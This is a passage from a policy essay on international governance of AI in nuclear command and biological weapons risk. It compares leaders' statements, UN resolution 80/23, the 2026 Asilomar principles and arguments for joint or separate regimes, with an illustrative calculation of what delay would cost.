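Su, Chernavskikh and Wan would keep the general promise, extend it to all nine nuclear-armed states and add specific limits on AI in particular systems. In the October report, Su and colleagues propose a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an early and fairly easy step. The ban might have to cover any autonomous vehicle able to carry a nuclear weapon, because states could otherwise evade it by calling their vehicles conventional. Chernavskikh and Palayer favour requiring several people to authorise nuclear use, checking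 information against independent sources and training officers to question AI output. Only governments and their armed forces could carry out these measures.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed

The broadest promise by nuclear-armed states came in 2022, when Britain, France and the United States undertook, in a paper for that year's NPT review conference, to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". In September 2024 more than 60 countries, including Pakistan, endorsed the same wording at a summit on military AI in South Korea. China attended but did not endorse it. The summit's non-binding document also calls for keeping AI from helping states or terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons, so it is a small example of joint governance.

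Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan quote both governments' accounts of the meeting. In the Chinese account, the two presidents stressed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House account adds that they stressed "the need to consider carefully the potential risks". The statement mattered chiefly because it put China on record.

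The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which makes it much narrower than the 2022 wording. That wording also covers actions that inform the decision, and so extends to early warning and decision support. Under the Biden–Xi statement, software could detect an apparent attack, judge it to be nuclear, rank the possible responses and present one to the president. Both governments would still have kept their word as long as a person made the final choice. The statement does not define human control or give either side a way to check what the other is doing.

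Compliance would be very hard to check in any case. An inspector can count missile silos, but a silo looks the same whatever software processes the warning data. Even with access to the software, the inspector would struggle to tell how much it had influenced a decision. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan consider the openness this would require practically impossible, even between cooperating states. The obstacles to verifying the BWC are different, so a method that solved one problem would probably not help with the other.

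### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly asked for much more a year later. On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In this resolution, which is not legally binding, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out any system that could start a decision on nuclear use by itself.

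None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan had already endorsed human control in some form, and the resolution's preamble cites the Biden–Xi statement and the British and French policy.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, reports the reasons the governments gave. The United States, the United Kingdom and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. The text mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves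 first. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose about them.

The American and Chinese votes are therefore consistent with the 2024 statement. Biden and Xi had agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Assembly wanted oversight of all the systems behind that decision, as well as published doctrine. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding text can create. The resolution did put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

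### The diplomacy of 2026

Before the 2026 NPT review conference, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states, submitted a paper on the nuclear risks of new technologies, including AI. Shaw and colleagues reported that negotiators then removed every reference to AI from the draft, and that the conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. A year earlier, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan had pointed out that the NPT is an awkward place to discuss AI because India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are outside the discussions of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Those five may fear that any limit agreed there would put them at a disadvantage.

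In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Both governments published the AI commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither version of the AI passage mentions nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which summarizes the White House statement, mentions them in connection with Iran.

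The passages also don't define "incident," so the two governments could use the channel to report a malfunctioning military system or to warn each other that someone had used a model to design a pathogen. If they used it for both, the channel would be a working example of joint governance between the two leading AI powers, although it would only carry information.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes him at length, but none of the quotes mention nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military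 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

As Bessent describes it, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it applies to every major military operation, which would surely include a nuclear strike. It may also be weaker. Biden and Xi affirmed human control, whereas Bessent spoke of a human being "involved", a word that also covers an officer who simply approves a machine's recommendation.

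## The Asilomar principles and the dispute over joint or separate regimes

The Asilomar Process covers both biological and nuclear weapons, whereas the AIxBio Global Forum leaves out nuclear weapons and the diplomacy on human control leaves out biology. It began with a conference on 8 and 9 April 2026 at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, then a new way of combining genes from different organisms. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in nearby Monterey, organised the 2026 meeting. Its announcement, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), reports that more than 100 experts attended, from AI companies, American national laboratories, foreign ministries and universities.

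At the James Martin Center's joint conference, staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke in the session on stopping states and terrorists from using AI to acquire weapons. But the organisers addressed remedies separately for each field. The programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists two presentations on governance for the last afternoon, Allison Berke's proposals for biology and Stephen Herzog's for nuclear weapons.

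### The seven principles

In June the organisers published seven principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conference's secretariat adopted them after the discussions, so they do not commit the participants or their employers. Only one principle explicitly addresses developers, but the content of the others shows who would have to act on them.

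| Principle, in brief | Who would mainly have to act |
|---|---|
| AI must protect human survival | Anyone who builds or deploys AI in either field |
| Humans must keep meaningful control of nuclear use | Nuclear-armed states |
| AI governance must support nonproliferation and stability | States |
| Developers must help to anticipate risks | AI developers |
| AI used for monitoring and verification must be responsible | Inspectors, governments and their suppliers |
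| Governance must include the whole world | States and international organisations |
| AI must not enable disinformation or attacks on facilities | Developers, governments and facility operators |

The principle on nuclear use goes much further than the Biden–Xi statement. Officials would have to be able to audit the data and logic of any AI that supports nuclear decisions, even during a crisis. Governments should also introduce new command systems only when these "are shown to decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use". That standard would be very hard to meet because there is no accepted way to measure the risk. Under the looser principle for developers, companies should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks grow, but Berke and colleagues set no threshold at which a company must withhold a model.

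The organisers want to strengthen the NPT and the BWC, not replace them. Shaw and colleagues argue that a forum can move faster than treaty reviews, which need consensus. They plan a second conference for April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. They report that several leading AI companies and multiple states, which they do not name, have endorsed a continuing process. They also admit that many firms do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

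### The case for joining

In biology, events in September 2026 support the organisers' main argument that developers may see dangerous capabilities first but need weapons experts to judge them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Anthropic documented misuse of its models that could support the development of biological weapons, and Google reported a user who was trying to produce a guide to making one. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model supplied information because the research was explicitly about attenuation (weakening a pathogen). Judging whether such a request is innocent requires a biologist. Both companies' reports concerned biology, so they do not show that developers would also see nuclear dangers first.

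A broader argument comes from the study of risk itself. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists uses a formula common in national security work:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

If AI raised each of the three factors by 20%, the risk would grow by about 73%, because the factors multiply (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728). The federation warns against treating the formula as a literal equation, because the factors influence one another, as when attackers adapt to defences.

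The formula explains well why AI could matter a great deal within each field, but it does not connect the fields. Biological and nuclear weapons each have their own threat, vulnerability and consequence, so an analyst gets two products and adds them. An analyst who thinks a biological attack could start a nuclear crisis has to estimate a third term and add that too. The federation does not do this. It describes its worst cases one field at a time, and the attacks whose consequences it calls "inherently cross-domain" are cyberattacks.

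Some governments already assess such dangers together. RAND's 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which the US government commissioned, covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. A common assessment helps a government compare risks and decide where to spend money, but it does not imply a common regime. For example, nobody proposes a joint regime for supervolcanoes and nuclear weapons.

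Rumtin Sepasspour and Courtney Tee go further in a 2024 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article titled "Global threats don't happen in silos. They shouldn't be managed separately, either." The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction and military AI. This is a fair case for coordination inside governments, where one ministry's problem can easily become another's. But because the argument applies to so many risks, it gives no special reason to pair biological risks with nuclear ones. Advocates of a joint regime need to show either that the two risks interact or that one measure can reduce both.

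### Nuclear policy towards a biological attack

The best evidence that biological and nuclear risks interact is in nuclear doctrine. India's 2003 doctrine keeps open the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the NPT, but reserved the right to adjust that promise as biological weapons developed and spread. The 2018 review extended this reservation to other technologies that could be used for non-nuclear strategic attacks.

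The 2010 reservation made nuclear policy depend on progress in biotechnology. Under such a policy, AI that made biological weapons deadlier would also give Washington a reason to threaten nuclear use more widely, even if nobody carried out a biological attack.

There is very little evidence beyond doctrine. No state has ever answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and governments threaten to do so partly to deter attacks, so the threats are a poor guide to what leaders would do. COVID-19 is weak evidence against the idea that a biological crisis would lead to nuclear escalation. American and Chinese officials blamed each other's countries for the pandemic, but no publicly known nuclear alert followed. However, this is only one case, and the two countries were not on the brink of war.

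Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side, and that AI does not remove those drawbacks. This is a reason to expect few deliberate attacks by states. It reduces the expected interaction between biological and nuclear risk but does not eliminate it, because a terrorist attack or a natural outbreak could also arouse suspicion during a crisis. Fabricated evidence of a biological attack could do the same, and might frighten a government into raising its nuclear alert level. The Asilomar principle on disinformation covers false reports about the use of nuclear and biological weapons.

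The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes another route, in which rivalry over AI leads China to suspect that the United States wants biological weapons. The idea draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that suspicion in one area of rivalry spreads to others. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the likely result would be a biological arms race, which would still be several steps away from a nuclear crisis.

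### How much model release can control

The case for a shared control point is stronger because developers and legislators already group the risks. Jones (2025) notes in *From nuclear stability to AI safety* that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all wrote voluntary policies meant to limit chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify which test result should stop a release.

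Developers do not always treat biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks alike. OpenAI's April 2025 framework made biological and chemical capability one of its main tracked categories but put nuclear and radiological risk on a list for further research. The two thresholds in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment cover only chemical and biological weapons. Testing for biological and nuclear risks also requires different experts. Anthropic developed its nuclear safeguards with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, and much of the relevant knowledge is secret. A common rule on release can require both kinds of test, but different teams would have to carry them out.

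The nuclear benefit of such a rule depends on how much an AI model could help someone build a bomb, and technically advanced states have more to gain from that help than terrorists do. In a 2025 paper in *Risk Analysis*, David Allison and Stephen Herzog studied AI's effect on such states by modelling a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that help outsiders detect the effort. In their simulations, the first kind can advance too fast for detection to keep up, and they conclude that governments may also have to control the enabling technologies. This is a serious argument for including nuclear weapons in tests before release, but the results depend on the growth rates they assumed, and the simulations do not measure how much any current AI system helps.

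*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, notes that fear of AI in nuclear decisions has become part of the reasoning for limits on frontier AI in states like California. Whatever their other merits, those limits do almost nothing to reduce that danger, because rules on releasing models cannot govern a country's own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). California's SB 53 even excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

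Testing an AI model would not reveal most of the risk from its military use. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that AI's military effects depend on how armed forces build it into training, doctrine and routine. A model that is harmless when staff have an hour to check its output could be dangerous when they have only a minute.

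### The case for separate regimes

The history of the BWC is the best argument for keeping negotiations separate. In the 1960s, diplomats in Geneva treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. In 1968, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because agreement on chemical weapons looked much harder. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971. Negotiators then finished quickly, and the BWC opened for signature in 1972. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not follow until 1993. If negotiators had kept the two subjects together, the biological ban might have taken two decades longer.

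Lamberth and Scharre find in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often when a weapon has little military value, the rule is simple, few countries have to agree, and each can check on the others. A single treaty on biological and nuclear weapons would meet few of these conditions. It would cover both weapons that almost every state has renounced and weapons that nine states consider vital, and it would combine the complete ban on biological weapons with the NPT's more complicated bargain.

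Supporters of a joint regime can reply that separating biological from chemical weapons, as Britain proposed, produced a weak treaty. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing the BWC, which has no inspectorate, unlike the later chemical treaty. This is a strong criticism of the BWC, but it does not show that a joint negotiation would have done better. Moscow did not accept intrusive chemical inspections until the late 1980s, so the likely alternative in 1972 was no treaty. A better reply is that the Asilomar organisers do not propose to merge any negotiations, and experts can discuss both subjects even if a treaty on one stalls.

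Lewis also makes an objection that does apply to forums. He argues that every additional participant makes agreement harder, and that seating company leaders as equals with states risks turning negotiations into seminars. Shaw and colleagues answer that governments no longer dominate this technology and need the companies' knowledge early. Both points can be right, because developers have information that diplomats lack, but only governments can bind their own armed forces. Lewis thinks an agreement on AI would need the leaders of the major nuclear powers.

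Verification also differs between nuclear weapons, AI and biology. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement exists for harmful behaviour in an AI system, and neutron counts would not help with biology's dual-use equipment.

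Supporters of joint governance reply that some tools could serve both fields even if the inspections differ. Shaw and colleagues suggest using AI to combine satellite images, purchasing patterns and orders for biological materials. This would help intelligence analysts more than it would help the BWC, under which nobody is responsible for following up suspicious patterns. Jones argues more modestly that even if nuclear rules do not fit AI, nuclear specialists can teach others how rivals build norms and manage escalation, which requires contact between the fields but not common rules.

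The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky objected in 1998 to the category "weapons of mass destruction" because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ enormously in how many people they kill, how predictably they work and how well people can protect themselves. He feared that grouping them would hide the unique destructiveness of nuclear weapons and make nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack look proportionate. If he was right, a joint category could strengthen the interaction between biological and nuclear risks that supporters of joint governance hope to weaken. Supporters can correctly answer that product rules, such as a CBRN heading in a company's test plan, have nothing to do with retaliation. But a treaty or a joint declaration by states would need wording that gave no support to nuclear threats against biological attack.

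In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, but limited both to non-military uses. They can discuss a chatbot that helps an amateur work with a virus, but not software in a missile-warning centre. A joint regime would need another forum or a new mandate, which some military powers would probably resist. Supporters of a joint regime see this exclusion as a reason for an independent forum like Asilomar. Shaw and colleagues also complain that nuclear and biological arms control can be overlooked in larger conversations about AI. The same could happen to either subject in a forum that covers both, especially if the participating companies know much more about chatbots than about warning systems.

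Separate talks may also have better prospects. Perry World House thinks agreements on AI may be easier to reach in the nuclear field than in other areas, and has started a project to find proposals that both China and the United States could accept. Waiting for a settlement on biology would delay such talks.

### What a delay would cost

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on delay. Suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe, 0.2 points to the yearly risk of a nuclear one, and another 0.1 points through nuclear crises that a biological event sets off. The total is 0.8 points a year.

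| Added risk, in points a year | No new rules | Separate regimes | Joint regime that also halves the interaction | Joint regime that cuts everything by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Nuclear | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear crisis after a biological event | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.32 |

Separate regimes that halve the biological and nuclear risks also halve the interaction, because fewer biological events mean fewer chances for one to start a nuclear crisis. This leaves an annual risk of 0.40 points. A joint regime might also halve the remaining interaction, for instance by connecting outbreak investigators with the officials who manage nuclear crises, but that would lower the annual risk by only another 0.025 points. If negotiating the joint regime delays all the rules by one year, the risk in that year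 is 0.80 points instead of 0.40. Making up the extra 0.40 points takes 0.40 ÷ 0.025 = 16 years.

A joint regime looks better if it improves every rule. Suppose developers and weapons experts learn enough from each other to raise each cut from 50% to 60%. The joint regime would then gain 0.08 points a year and make up for the delay in five years. But if compromises between the two fields reduced each cut to 45%, the total would be 0.44 points, and the joint regime would never catch up.

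A larger interaction would also strengthen the case for a joint regime. If the interaction started at 0.4 points instead of 0.1, halving what remained would gain 0.1 points a year. A year's delay would lose 0.55 points, which would take five and a half years to make up. With the original numbers, a 20-year delay, about the gap between the biological and chemical treaties, would take 320 years to make up, or 100 years if joining improved every cut. A forum that meets while separate negotiations continue causes no such delay, so even a small gain from it would be a net benefit from the first year.
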